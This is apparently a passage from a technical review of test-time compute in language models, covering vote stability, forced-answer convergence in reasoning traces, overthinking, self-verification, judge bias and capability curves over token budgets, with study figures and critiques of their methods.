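Li and Long's certificates set an upper limit on the error rate of the vote itself, and they remain valid when an evaluator uses the same labelled questions to choose the number of samples. Ordinary limits can fail then, because the best set-up's score is partly due to luck. When Li and Long used 150 labelled questions to choose the best of 25 set-ups, a standard 95% limit was below the error rate on the remaining questions in 22.5% of trials, instead of the intended 5%.

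In their main test, they used 659 labelled GSM8K problems to choose among majority votes over 1, 3, 5 and 9 samples from GPT-4.1 mini. They chose the five-sample vote and certified, with 95% confidence, that its error rate was at most 10.9%. Its error rate on held-out problems was 3.9%. On MATH-500, with 250 labelled problems, the certified limit was 47.0% and the held-out error rate was 29.6%. Both limits are loose, but an evaluator without labels could not have ruled out an error rate of 100%.

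### Ranking models by the stability of their votes

If stable votes were a sign of capability, the model with higher agreement would usually be more accurate. Ding's data allow six comparisons, each between models that answered the same questions. The figures for GPT-4.1 mini vary because different students tested it on different sets of questions.

| Comparison | Benchmark | Agreement | Majority answer right | Higher agreement, higher accuracy? |
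|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano → mini | GPQA | 76% → 83% | 40% → 51% | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 nano → mini | AIME | 39% → 51% | 23% → 32% | Yes |
| Mini, direct → step by step | GPQA | 80% → 79% | 52% → 58% | No |
| Mini, direct → step by step | AIME | 58% → 61% | 36% → 44% | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 mini → GPT-4.1 | GPQA | 82% → 89% | 52% → 48% | No |
| GPT-4.1 mini → GPT-4.1 | AIME | 46% → 46% | 24% → 17% | Equal agreement |

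The option with higher agreement was also the more accurate one in three of the six comparisons. Some of the differences are small enough to be chance, but this is a poor record for a ranking method. In a smaller test of Anthropic's models on 48 GPQA questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was the most self-consistent, with average agreement of 94%. Its majority answer was right on 58% of questions, compared with 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap is only about two questions, too small to show that Sonnet was better, but Opus's higher agreement was not evidence that it was more accurate.

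An evaluator can change how often a model's sampled answers agree without changing the model's ability. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question directly, with probabilities of 45%, 30% and 25% for three options. Halving the temperature squares these probabilities and rescales them to 57%, 25% and 18%. The votes become more stable, but the most likely answer stays the same, and so does the accuracy of a vote over many samples. Two models' default settings may differ in the same way.

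Ranking is much easier with labels. Li and Long compared a nine-sample vote with a single sample from Qwen2.5-7B on the same GSM8K problems. They needed 935 labelled problems to establish that the vote was better by looking at the difference on each problem. They would have needed about 21,000 to certify each error rate separately until the two ranges no longer overlapped. The paired comparison needs fewer labels because only the problems on which the two results differ affect it.

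Adding problems also improves an estimate of average accuracy more than adding samples per problem. In the GSM8K logs that Bay and Yearick analyzed, problems varied so much in difficulty that 10,000 samples from one problem gave about as much information about average accuracy as one sample from each of two problems.

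## Longer reasoning and changed answers

Voting compares answers from separate samples. A reasoning model can also change its answer partway through a single sample, but it normally gives a final answer only at the end, so researchers have to interrupt it to see what it would answer earlier. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, used the following method:

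1. Let the model finish reasoning about a question, and save the text.
2. Cut the text after the first sentence, add the marker that ends the reasoning, and make the model answer immediately.
3. Do the same after two sentences, three sentences and so on.
4. Find the earliest cut from which every answer matches the last one.

If the answer stays the same from the seventh of ten sentences onwards, it has converged after 70% of the reasoning. The resulting series of answers resembles the log of a chess search, except that a chess program chooses a move at every depth, while a language model may not have worked out an answer yet when the researcher forces it to give one.

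Convergence is also visible only in hindsight. *Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) gives the example of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, calculating an angle in a pie chart. Its forced answer was the correct 107 degrees after 1,235 tokens, but it later changed to 106. By 1,573 tokens it was 107 again, and it stayed there. An observer who had seen only the answers up to 1,235 tokens could not have known that the next ones would be different.

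Researchers can force answers this way only if they control the model's reasoning text, so they mostly use open models. The models described here have 4 to 70 billion parameters, where the size is known, and are far less capable than the frontier models of late 2026. Their budgets are also small, at most 32,000 tokens per question, while some agents use millions.

### How early answers settle

Liu and Wang reported that answers to mathematics problems typically converged after about 60% of the reasoning steps. For R1-Qwen-32B, the most common convergence points were later, at around 80% on GSM8K and MATH-500 and 90% on AIME 2024 and GPQA. On NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, the most common point was close to zero, so the reasoning rarely changed the answer.

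Datta and colleagues found even more stability in Qwen3-4B. Its answer changed on only 32% of questions, and it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. But the 32% is an average over four very different tasks. Not counting brief changes, the model changed its answer on 77% of mathematics problems with numerical answers, compared with 37% of search queries, 33% of multiple-choice questions and 1% of questions about which software tool to use.

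Datta and colleagues also used three harder tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions:

| Test | Final answer right | Answer never changed | Reasoning tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.2% | 39.2% | 50% |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.1% | 35.5% | 46% |
| AIME 2026 | 72.7% | 27.2% | 16% |

The answers were most stable and least accurate on Humanity's Last Exam. Only 5.2% of the final answers were right, so the model gave the same wrong answer from start to finish on at least 34% of the questions. The tests' formats may explain part of the difference in stability, since a model has far more possible answers to switch between on AIME than on multiple-choice GPQA. Still, using stability to judge reliability would have ranked the three sets of answers in reverse order.

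A model's stable answers can also be the correct ones when it is good at the task. Brown and colleagues labelled 40,000 points in Qwen3-4B's reasoning on moderately difficult maths problems, first by whether the model's answer had settled and then using the known correct answers. The two sets of labels differed at only 689 points.

The measured convergence point also depends on the method. On MATH-500, Brown and colleagues found that 87.8% of Qwen3-4B's reasoning traces settled on the right answer before the end, at a median of 21% of the way through. Liu and Wang's most common convergence point on the same benchmark was about 80%. The two studies used different models, but they also measured convergence differently. Brown and colleagues sampled at most 40 points per trace, and their 21% covers only right answers. Liu and Wang forced an answer after every sentence, which gave them more chances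 to catch a brief change late in the trace.

Early convergence suggests an obvious way to save compute, which is to stop the model once it has given the same answer several times in a row. Liu and Wang tried this with R1-Qwen-32B:

| Benchmark | Full reasoning, answer right | Stopped after repeated answers, answer right | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 35.0% | 38.4% | 37% |
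| GSM8K | 89.4% | 87.6% | 18% |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 55.0% | 75% |
| GPQA Diamond | 33.3% | 14.1% | 76% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 13.3% | 82% |

The rule worked well on the factual questions and tolerably on grade-school mathematics. On the harder benchmarks, many of the repeated answers were wrong, and the model would have corrected them if it had continued.

### What a forced answer measures

Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, investigated why repeated answers are unreliable. They saved complete reasoning traces from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and forced an answer every 64 tokens. On MATH-500, the first answer that a 7-billion-parameter model gave three times in a row without hedging was right 50.5% of the time. The final answers in the same traces were right 90.7% of the time.

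Two annotators then examined all 134 cases from an earlier test of this model in which the forced answers had agreed on something wrong. They found that:

- In 56.7% of cases, the model had not converged on an answer at all. The forced answer was a guess, a placeholder or a number from the middle of the calculation.
- In 18.7%, the answer was an artifact of the format, such as an option letter for a question without options.
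- In only 24.6% had the model settled on a wrong answer.

In one problem, the model had to find a cosine whose correct value was −24/25. It answered 0 at the first interruption and repeated that answer 27 times in a row, over nearly half of the trace, before reaching the right one. In another, it had to find what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches. From token 384 to token 1,600, every forced answer was the letter D, although the question was not multiple choice. The model gave the correct answer, 1/8, only at the last interruption.

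These percentages come from one small model on one benchmark, with traces cut off at 3,072 tokens. Mo and colleagues point out that they collected these cases with a rule that required only a few matching answers, and that unfinished reasoning is most common under such a rule. The share of settled errors could be much higher for a stronger model, or at the end of a longer trace.

A broader test on six combinations of model and benchmark supports the same explanation. Mo and colleagues made the model answer twice at each point in its reasoning, using differently worded requests. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Over whole traces, the two wordings produced correct answers almost equally often, so neither was clearly better. If the model had already settled on an answer, even a wrong one, both requests should usually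 have retrieved it.

This is a problem for change rates because an evaluator normally uses the same wording throughout, so a placeholder produced by that wording can repeat many times and look like a stable answer. When a real answer replaces it, the evaluator records a changed answer, although the model had not reached one before. Using two wordings at each point would reveal many of these cases, much as rerunning a system at the same budget reveals sampling noise.

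Requiring a longer run of identical answers helps, but it has a drawback. The figures below cover 3,420 traces from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The middle column excludes traces that ran out of budget before the model finished.

| Identical answers required | Stops at an answer the model later abandoned | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 92% |
| 3 | 33.7% | 76% |
| 5 | 20.5% | 60% |
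| 12 | 10.6% | 32% |
| 24 | 7.0% | 13% |
| 30 | 7.2% | 8% |

The error remains even with 30 identical answers. Successive forced answers come from the same line of reasoning, so an early mistake can affect all of them. Thirty matching answers from one trace are therefore much weaker evidence than thirty from independent samples.

Agreement at the end of a trace was also a weak sign of correctness. When the last five forced answers matched, the final answer was right 90.4% of the time, about the same as across all traces. Only agreement over the entire trace was more informative. It occurred in 186 of 1,500 traces, and 97.8% of those ended with the right answer. These may have been easy problems that the model could solve immediately.

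Other signals are better than agreement at predicting when it is safe to stop. Mo and colleagues tested 3,520 rules based on agreement, and none met even the loosest of their three targets, saving 30% of tokens while losing at most 3.5 points of accuracy. DEER, which instead uses the model's confidence in a trial answer at natural breaks in the reasoning, saved 28% of tokens and lost only 0.3 points.

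Brown and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to end its reasoning at points where its answer had settled. On MATH-500, the trained model used 40% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.7%. They also took equally long pieces of reasoning that had already reached the right answer and tested whether the model's probability of stopping there predicted which answers would survive further reasoning. The trained model scored about 0.70, while the original scored 0.495, about the same as chance (0.5).

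### Helpful and harmful changes

Researchers who know the right answers can count helpful and harmful changes separately. Zhou and colleagues did so for two 32-billion-parameter models, R1-32B and s1-32B, on 60 AIME problems. They report that harmful changes began to outnumber helpful ones at about 7,000 tokens for R1-32B and 5,000 for s1-32B. On MATH-500, this happened at about 2,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 8,000 for the hardest. Reasoning for so long that a right answer changes to a wrong one is often called overthinking.

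However, the published counts for R1-32B cannot all be correct. From 1,000 tokens onwards, they include 142 helpful changes and 31 harmful ones, which would be a net gain of 111 right answers on only 60 problems. From 8,000 tokens onwards, they include 43 helpful changes and 61 harmful ones, which would lower accuracy by 30 points. But reported accuracy rose from 53.8% at 8,000 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, and was still 54.9% at 16,000.

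The accuracy figures are more plausible. They show a peak at about 12,000 tokens, well after the supposed crossover at 7,000, followed by a decline equivalent to about half a problem out of 60. On GPQA Diamond, R1-32B peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000, a loss of about five questions. So the evidence that longer reasoning has diminishing returns is much stronger than the evidence that it lowers accuracy.

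Zhou and colleagues also read 80 of the harmful changes. In 54, the model explicitly reconsidered a right answer and rejected it. In 16, it tried a different method and made a mistake, and in the other 10, its text became repetitive or unfocused. These examples show that models sometimes reason their way out of a right answer, but not how often.

Zhou and colleagues made the models continue after they had tried to finish, which could itself cause mistakes. As a check, they looked at traces that R1-32B had ended by itself. The model was right on 71.9% of problems when it used fewer than 4,000 tokens, but on only 44.7% when it used more than 12,000. This comparison is weak evidence of overthinking, because the model also writes more on harder problems. A fair test would compare shorter and longer reasoning on the same problem.

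In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested four models of 8 to 70 billion parameters on the same questions with limits of 64 to 4,096 tokens. The largest losses were on GPQA, where an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 25.8% of questions correctly at one limit but incorrectly at a larger one. When they excluded answers that the limit had cut off, the figure fell to 19.1%. They interpret the remaining losses as overthinking.

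The design of the experiment makes this interpretation doubtful. The budget was only a cut-off, and the prompts didn't mention it. The models also ran at temperature zero, which should make them choose the same words each time. If a model finishes its answer in 900 tokens, raising the limit from 1,024 to 2,048 should not change that answer, so rerun noise is the most likely cause when two complete answers differ. Guedes de Souza and Panisson ran the 8-billion-parameter model through three different hosting companies, which may have added to the noise. They report no repeated runs at the same budget, which would have measured it.

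They also found that these losses mostly occurred on different questions for each model. Only 6% to 14% of the questions with losses had them in more than one of the four models. Each model may overthink different questions, but random noise would produce much the same pattern.

Their results do show that the token budget can determine which model looks most capable. With 256 tokens on GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B scored 62.4% and Qwen3-32B scored 7.7%. With 4,096 tokens, Llama scored 78% and Qwen about 92%. Qwen's reasoning is long, so the small budget usually cut it off before it could answer. Comparing the models' change rates between these budgets would mostly have measured how much each model writes.

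Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, distinguish harmful overthinking from verbose overthinking, in which a model keeps reasoning after it has reached the right answer but ends with the same answer. They forced an answer after each step of a trace and counted it as harmful overthinking if any of these answers was right but the final one was wrong. They mostly studied models that reason about images, but also tested two on text alone:

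| Model and benchmark | No reasoning, right | Full reasoning, right | Right at some point, wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 22.1% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 33.3% |

Stopping each trace at its first right answer would have raised Qwen3's score on GPQA from 55.8% to 77.9%, but this requires knowing the right answers in advance.

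The figures in the last column also include lucky guesses. On a question with four options, five random guesses would include the right answer at least once 76% of the time. Qwen3's traces on GPQA averaged about 125 steps, with a forced answer after each. Consecutive answers are usually far from independent, so the effect is smaller than this calculation suggests, but it could still be large.

Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck cannot explain the pattern, because in their tests with images harmful overthinking was more common on open-ended questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing is easier. The high rate on AIME is further evidence against luck, since a random guess there would be right only once in a thousand times. They also repeated one test with the request for an answer reworded. This had more effect than any other change they tried, but largely the same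 questions needed the most reasoning. Luck therefore seems unlikely to explain all the losses, though it probably inflates the GPQA figures.

Mo and colleagues, by contrast, found that further reasoning was overwhelmingly helpful. They looked at the 216 cases in which a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters had given 12 identical forced answers and later abandoned that answer:

| Change after 12 identical answers | Cases |
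|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 155 |
| Wrong to another wrong answer | 45 |
| Right to wrong | 16 |

These results are compatible because the researchers compared different pairs of answers. Mo and colleagues compared an early answer with the one the model gave when it stopped naturally. More than 90% of their traces ended with the right answer, so most changes could only be improvements. Caldarella and colleagues compared the best answer in each trace with the last one, which can reveal losses but never gains. Their figures for no reasoning and full reasoning show a large net benefit. Zhou and colleagues included answers given after the model had tried to stop, when there were fewer wrong answers left to correct and more right answers to lose.

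A changed answer is more likely to help early in the reasoning than after the point where the model would otherwise have stopped. When changes become more likely to hurt than help depends on the model and the difficulty of the question.

### Questions that reasoning cannot settle

Longer reasoning helps most when a model can work out the answer from information it already has, which it can't do for a fact like a stranger's date of birth. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 models on factual questions without access to outside sources. The models included open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, as well as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were leading commercial models in 2025 but are now well behind the frontier.

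Only the two Gemini models became consistently more accurate with larger budgets, partly because they could not finish reasoning within the smallest ones. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. GPT-5 gained a few points between low and medium effort on FRAMES, a test that requires combining several facts, but gained nothing more at high effort.

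On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, extra reasoning often led to more wrong answers. The share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 points for GPT-5 and by 25 points for the open model gpt-oss-20b. Both models were told to say "I don't know" unless they were sure. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined to answer at the lower reasoning setting.

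If answers are scored only as right or wrong, a change from "I don't know" to a false claim counts as a switch between two wrong answers. Accuracy stays the same, but the model has become less reliable for anyone who acts on its answers. The opposite change also occurs. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors with more reasoning, but in 93% of the cases where an error disappeared on SimpleQA, the model had declined to answer instead of finding the right answer.

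Zhao and colleagues explain the small gains with an argument from information theory. Everything a model writes while reasoning comes from the question, the model's fixed parameters and random choices. If these contain no information about an arbitrary fact, the reasoning can't contain any either. More compute may still help a model retrieve or combine facts it has learned, as with GPT-5 on FRAMES, but more compute can't supply missing facts.

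In the traces Zhao and colleagues examined, gpt-oss-20b sometimes moved from a tentative guess to a confident claim by inventing supporting details. The wrong answer it finally gave first appeared 46% of the way through its reasoning at low effort, but 17% of the way through at high effort. They take this as a sign that longer reasoning reinforces early mistakes. However, the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens at high effort than at low effort. When position is measured as a proportion of the trace, a model can seem to settle sooner just because it writes for longer afterwards.

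Liu and Wang's results on NaturalQuestions also suggest that extra reasoning does little to help models recall facts. All five of their models, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters, were 0.8 to 4 points more accurate when they stopped after repeating an answer. Liu and Wang inspected the traces by hand and found that full reasoning sometimes led a model to change a correct answer.

Opinion questions have no right answer, so a changed answer is neither helpful nor harmful. For these questions, the change rate can measure only how consistent a model is, and that consistency depends on whether the model can see its earlier answers, as in Huang and Zhang's experiment. A model could therefore keep the same opinion throughout one chain of reasoning and give a different one in the next.

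## Search, checking and agents with larger budgets

In test-time search, the system produces several candidate answers and a judge chooses one. The judge may be the same model, a different model or a program that runs tests. Extra compute can go into producing more candidates or checking them more carefully.

Pass@N is the share of questions on which at least one of N attempts is right. It is the highest score a judge can reach by choosing among those attempts. Better choices could raise scores substantially even for recent frontier models. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) cites results from Terminal-Bench 4, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line. Pass@5 was 13.0 points above the single-attempt score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points above it for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

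A changed answer is evidence of improvement only if the judge can tell better answers from worse ones. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right on each of many yes/no questions. It makes a second, independent attempt, and a judge decides which of the two answers to keep. On 25% of questions the first attempt is wrong and the second right, and on another 25% it is the other way round. If the judge picks the right answer with probability q whenever the two differ, then

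helpful changes = 25% × q

harmful changes = 25% × (1 − q)

change rate = 25%

gain in accuracy = 25% × (2q − 1)

The change rate doesn't depend on q, the probability that the judge is right. All three of the following judges change a quarter of the answers, but a perfect judge raises accuracy from 50% to 75%, a coin flip leaves it at 50%, and a judge that is right 30% of the time lowers it to 40%.

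### Self-verification after voting has levelled off

Majority voting is one way of choosing, and it can do no better than the model's most common answers. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, tested whether a model could get past this limit by checking its own work. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, in the following way:

1. The model answers a question 200 times.
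2. The model checks each answer 50 times. In each check it rewrites the answer as a formal proof, looks for errors and gives a verdict of right or wrong. The answer's score is the share of checks that call it right.
3. If the leading answers score within five percentage points of each other and disagree, the model compares them in pairs, 100 times per pair. The answer that wins the most pairings is the final one.

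| Method | AIME 2024 (15 problems) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Vote over 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Vote over 1,000 | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| Self-verification of 200 | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. But the vote's accuracy had clearly levelled off. It rose almost not at all between 200 and 1,000 samples, and on AIME a vote over 10,000 samples was no more accurate than one over 50. Self-verification was still improving at 200 candidates, but it used far more compute than the 200-sample vote, with 50 checks on each of 200 answers, or 10,000 per question. Spending the same compute on more votes would probably have improved accuracy little.

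One AIME problem shows how voting and self-verification can give different answers. The right answer, 601, appeared once in 200 samples, while the wrong answer, 1, appeared 124 times, so the vote returned 1. The checks scored the 601 solution at 98% and every solution that answered 1 at 36% or less, so self-verification chose 601.

Checking does not always beat voting. On MATH, the scores alone led to 457 right answers, three fewer than the vote, and self-verification beat the vote only with the pairwise comparisons. *Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) reports similarly mixed results with newer models. In several of its tests, checking individual claims brought steadier gains than adding votes, but voting was sometimes ahead at intermediate budgets, and checks added little where the most common answer was already reliable.

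Zhao and colleagues found that, on questions with at least one right candidate, the judge's final choice was right more often as the pool grew, even though a larger pool contains more wrong answers to reject. Their explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to include a right answer with a clear, complete argument, which is easier to verify than a right answer whose argument has gaps.

### Rankings that settle with a wrong answer on top

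Buvanesh and colleagues studied what happens when a model keeps spending compute on judging its own answers. For any pair of one right and one wrong candidate, let p be the probability that the judge scores the wrong one at least as high as the right one. They split this error into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. At p = 50%, each is 25%. At p = 100%, the variance is zero and the squared bias is 100%, because the judge makes the same mistake every time.

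Averaging more scores reduces random variation, so p moves towards 0 or 1 depending on which candidate has the higher average score. Extra checking therefore corrects mistakes when the right candidate scores higher on average, but makes them more consistent when the wrong one does. An evaluator without labels would see the judge's choices settle in both cases.

The experiment used two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, on mathematics, programming and puzzles. Each produced 128 candidates per question, then scored them in random groups of four for up to 20 rounds. Between rounds 10 and 20, the variance fell by 19% to 28%, while the squared bias changed by at most 8%. By round 20, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error, and Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that it would make up 91% to 99% with unlimited scoring. The accuracy of the chosen answers levelled off an average of 14.3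 points below pass@128. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, chose among eight candidates per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, its accuracy also levelled off, about 9 points below pass@8.

These findings are compatible with the gains from self-verification in Gemini 1.5 Pro, because a larger pool of candidates can raise the accuracy of the chosen answer while raising pass@N even more. With one earlier checking method, going from 8 to 128 candidates on programming problems improved accuracy modestly, but the gap between accuracy and pass@N grew from about 5 points to 11.

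Extra candidates can also lower accuracy when a model merges them into new answers. In one such method, increasing the pool from 8 to 128 candidates used about 16 times as much compute and lowered final accuracy by 6 points. On one problem, a few candidates contained calls to outside tools, which the test didn't support. The model copied these calls from round to round, and the share of candidates with tool calls rose from 5.8% to 40%. When the experimenters kept only the better-scoring half of the pool after each round, the tool calls almost disappeared and final accuracy on the problem rose from 40% to 87%.

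Comparing candidates can reduce bias. One competition problem asked for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers. Of 128 solutions, 45 reached the right answer, 1/576, but 67 gave 576 because they assumed all three numbers were greater than 1. The model gave one of these wrong solutions a score of 10 in 19 of 20 evaluations when scoring it alone, but a 1 or 2 in 17 of 20 when scoring it in random groups of four. In one of these groups, a competing answer of 1/576 led the model to question the assumption.

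Using a different model as the judge can also help. When GPT-OSS-20B judged Qwen3.5-4B's solutions, the chosen answer was right on 75.0% of the mathematics problems, up from 67.6% when Qwen judged its own. On programming problems, the figure rose from 57.0% to 71.6%.

Some judges' choices also depend on the order in which they see the candidates. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, showed models 1,858 pairs of machine-learning experiment designs, one from a published paper and the other a copy with a planted flaw. The best models identified the sounder design in both orders on about 78% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 66% of single presentations but was right in both orders on only 43% of pairs, so its choice must have depended on the order in about 46% of them. A search that used such a judge could change its answer because the candidates arrived in a different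 order. The benchmark left out pairs that a panel of models found easy, so the remaining pairs were harder than average. Human reviewers' verdicts suggest that about 14% of them were not valid tests.

### Robot actions that differ without mattering

A judge cannot improve the result if all the candidates lead to the same one. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, found this in an audit of Cosmos Policy, a model that generates a robot's actions and predicts what will follow. They warn that extra compute "can change outputs without improving control".

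One experiment took 263 situations from simulated kitchen tasks and had the model propose eight courses of action in each. Every proposal was then replayed twice from the same situation to see which ones succeeded. Choosing by the model's own value estimates gave a success rate 1.66 points lower than choosing at random. Even a judge that used the replayed outcomes gained only 1.40 points over random choice, which was within the margin of error.

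In 82% of the situations, all eight proposals had the same outcome in both replays. The proposed actions in those situations were just as varied as in the others. An evaluator who counted changed actions could therefore have recorded a high change rate in situations where choosing a different proposal would not have affected the outcome.

The audit also found a fault in the simulator that sometimes gave the robot corrupted camera images without an error message. It affected 0.67% of episodes when the robot acted directly, but up to 65% in a planning set-up that used much more compute per decision. Some of the difference between small and large budgets could therefore come from the corrupted images. Taking eight simple samples caused no corruption in 40 episodes, so the problem came from how the planner used its compute. Liu and colleagues used only clean data for their tests of selection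 and limit their conclusions to this one model and simulator.

### Capability curves over budget

Agents can often get better feedback than their own judgment, for example by running the code they wrote. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on 15 hard programming tasks. With 1,000 tokens, making several separate attempts solved 80% of the tasks, while revising one program in response to feedback solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, separate attempts solved 78% and revision solved 93%. Revision reached almost 100% at 20,000 tokens, while separate attempts levelled off well below that.

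The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran much larger budget sweeps in 2026. In its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents had up to 50 million tokens for each narrow cybersecurity task. About 8% of the tasks took agents more than 10 million tokens to solve. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, and newer models kept improving at budgets where older ones had largely stopped. AISI cautions that the samples were too small to give precise success rates.

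A follow-up, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, describes a model's ability as a curve of its score at each budget. AISI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models on narrow cyber tasks, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. Progress over the previous year also looked about 60% faster at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

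The size of the gain depends heavily on the task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, and compared scores at the largest budget in common use with scores at a larger one:

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Increase in budget | Average gain, points |
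|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times | 0.3 |

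On HealthBench, a 625-fold increase in tokens added almost nothing because every model had already levelled off within the usual budget. The small gains on the two programming benchmarks are less informative, since the usual budgets were already large and were raised only slightly. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems.

These curves measure how well models produce right answers, but not how well they choose among the answers they produce. A model could submit many answers in one run, and the run counted as a success if any was right. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their right answers.

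The runs also show how often answers stopped changing. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when another model judged at least three submissions in a row to be equivalent. The middle column below covers runs where the model received no feedback, and the last column combines runs with and without feedback.

| Benchmark | Ended in repeated answers | At least one right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 98.1% | 41.7% |
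| FrontierMath | 94.2% | 62.5% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 92.1% | 67.3% |
| TerminalBench | 65.5% | 65.7% |

Answers settled most often on the benchmark with the lowest success rate. Settling was a poor guide to accuracy, though this comparison doesn't prove that settled answers are worse, because the benchmarks' formats differ. On Humanity's Last Exam, 46.2% of the runs with feedback ended because the model kept submitting an equivalent answer after being told that its answer was wrong.

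### The same change rate in three different systems

A performance curve can flatten because the system is stuck or because it has little left to do. McFadyen and colleagues compared models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. They report that the oldest and newest of these models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both levelled off within the tested budget, "likely for opposite reasons". Sonnet 4.5 seemed unable to get further, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

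The same ambiguity affects change rates. In this made-up example, three systems answer 100 questions at a small and a large budget, and each changes ten answers:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at small budget | 92 | 20 | 50 |
| Wrong to right | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Right to wrong | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong to other wrong | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Right at large budget | 93 | 20 | 60 |
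| **Change rate** | **10%** | **10%** | **10%** |
| Right among the 90 unchanged answers | 89 | 19 | 50 |

System A has little left to gain. System B mostly swaps one wrong answer for another and can't make use of the extra compute. Every change System C makes is an improvement. Their identical change rates don't show which system is the most capable or which would benefit most from a larger budget. Checking even ten unchanged answers from each would probably distinguish A from B, since we would expect about ten right answers from A and two from B.

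Change rates are just as hard to interpret when they differ. A low rate could come from a system like A or from a weak one that repeats its mistakes, and a high rate could come from a system that guesses or from one that has learned to use large budgets well.

The change rate can also rise and then fall as models improve. Suppose a model needs some minimum budget to solve each task, and better models need less. A weak model can't solve most of the tasks even at the larger of two budgets, so it gains little from the increase. A better model can solve many tasks at the larger budget but not the smaller one, so it gains a lot. A still better model solves most tasks at the smaller budget, so its gain is smaller again. If failed attempts always give the same output, the change rate rises and falls with this gain.

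Real models show parts of both trends. Newer ones gained more from extra tokens on AISI's cyber tasks. But McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models tended to gain less from repeated submissions on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, probably because more of their first answers were right. On all five benchmarks, newer models also gained less from splitting a fixed budget among separate runs. These trends are tentative because the comparisons include only six models.

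### What scores reveal that changes cannot

In July 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, surveyed ways to measure capability when performance depends on spending. They all start from a score function, s(x), which gives an agent's score when it spends x in money, tokens or time. An evaluator who can see only changed answers has no such function. Since the change rate caps how far the score can have moved, it still recovers a little of what METR's metrics measure:

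| Metric | What it measures | What changed answers alone can show |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | s(x) at one chosen budget | Nothing about the score |
| Score at the plateau | The score once extra spending adds little | Where a plateau might be, but not its height |
| Spending at a fixed score | The cheapest budget that reaches a target | Nothing, because the target is a score |
| Returns to spending | How fast the score rises with spending | A limit on the size of the effect, but not its direction |
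| Expenditure-adjusted score | The value of the result, allowing for its cost | Nothing about the value |
| Time horizon | The human effort that an agent's performance matches | Nothing about human equivalence |
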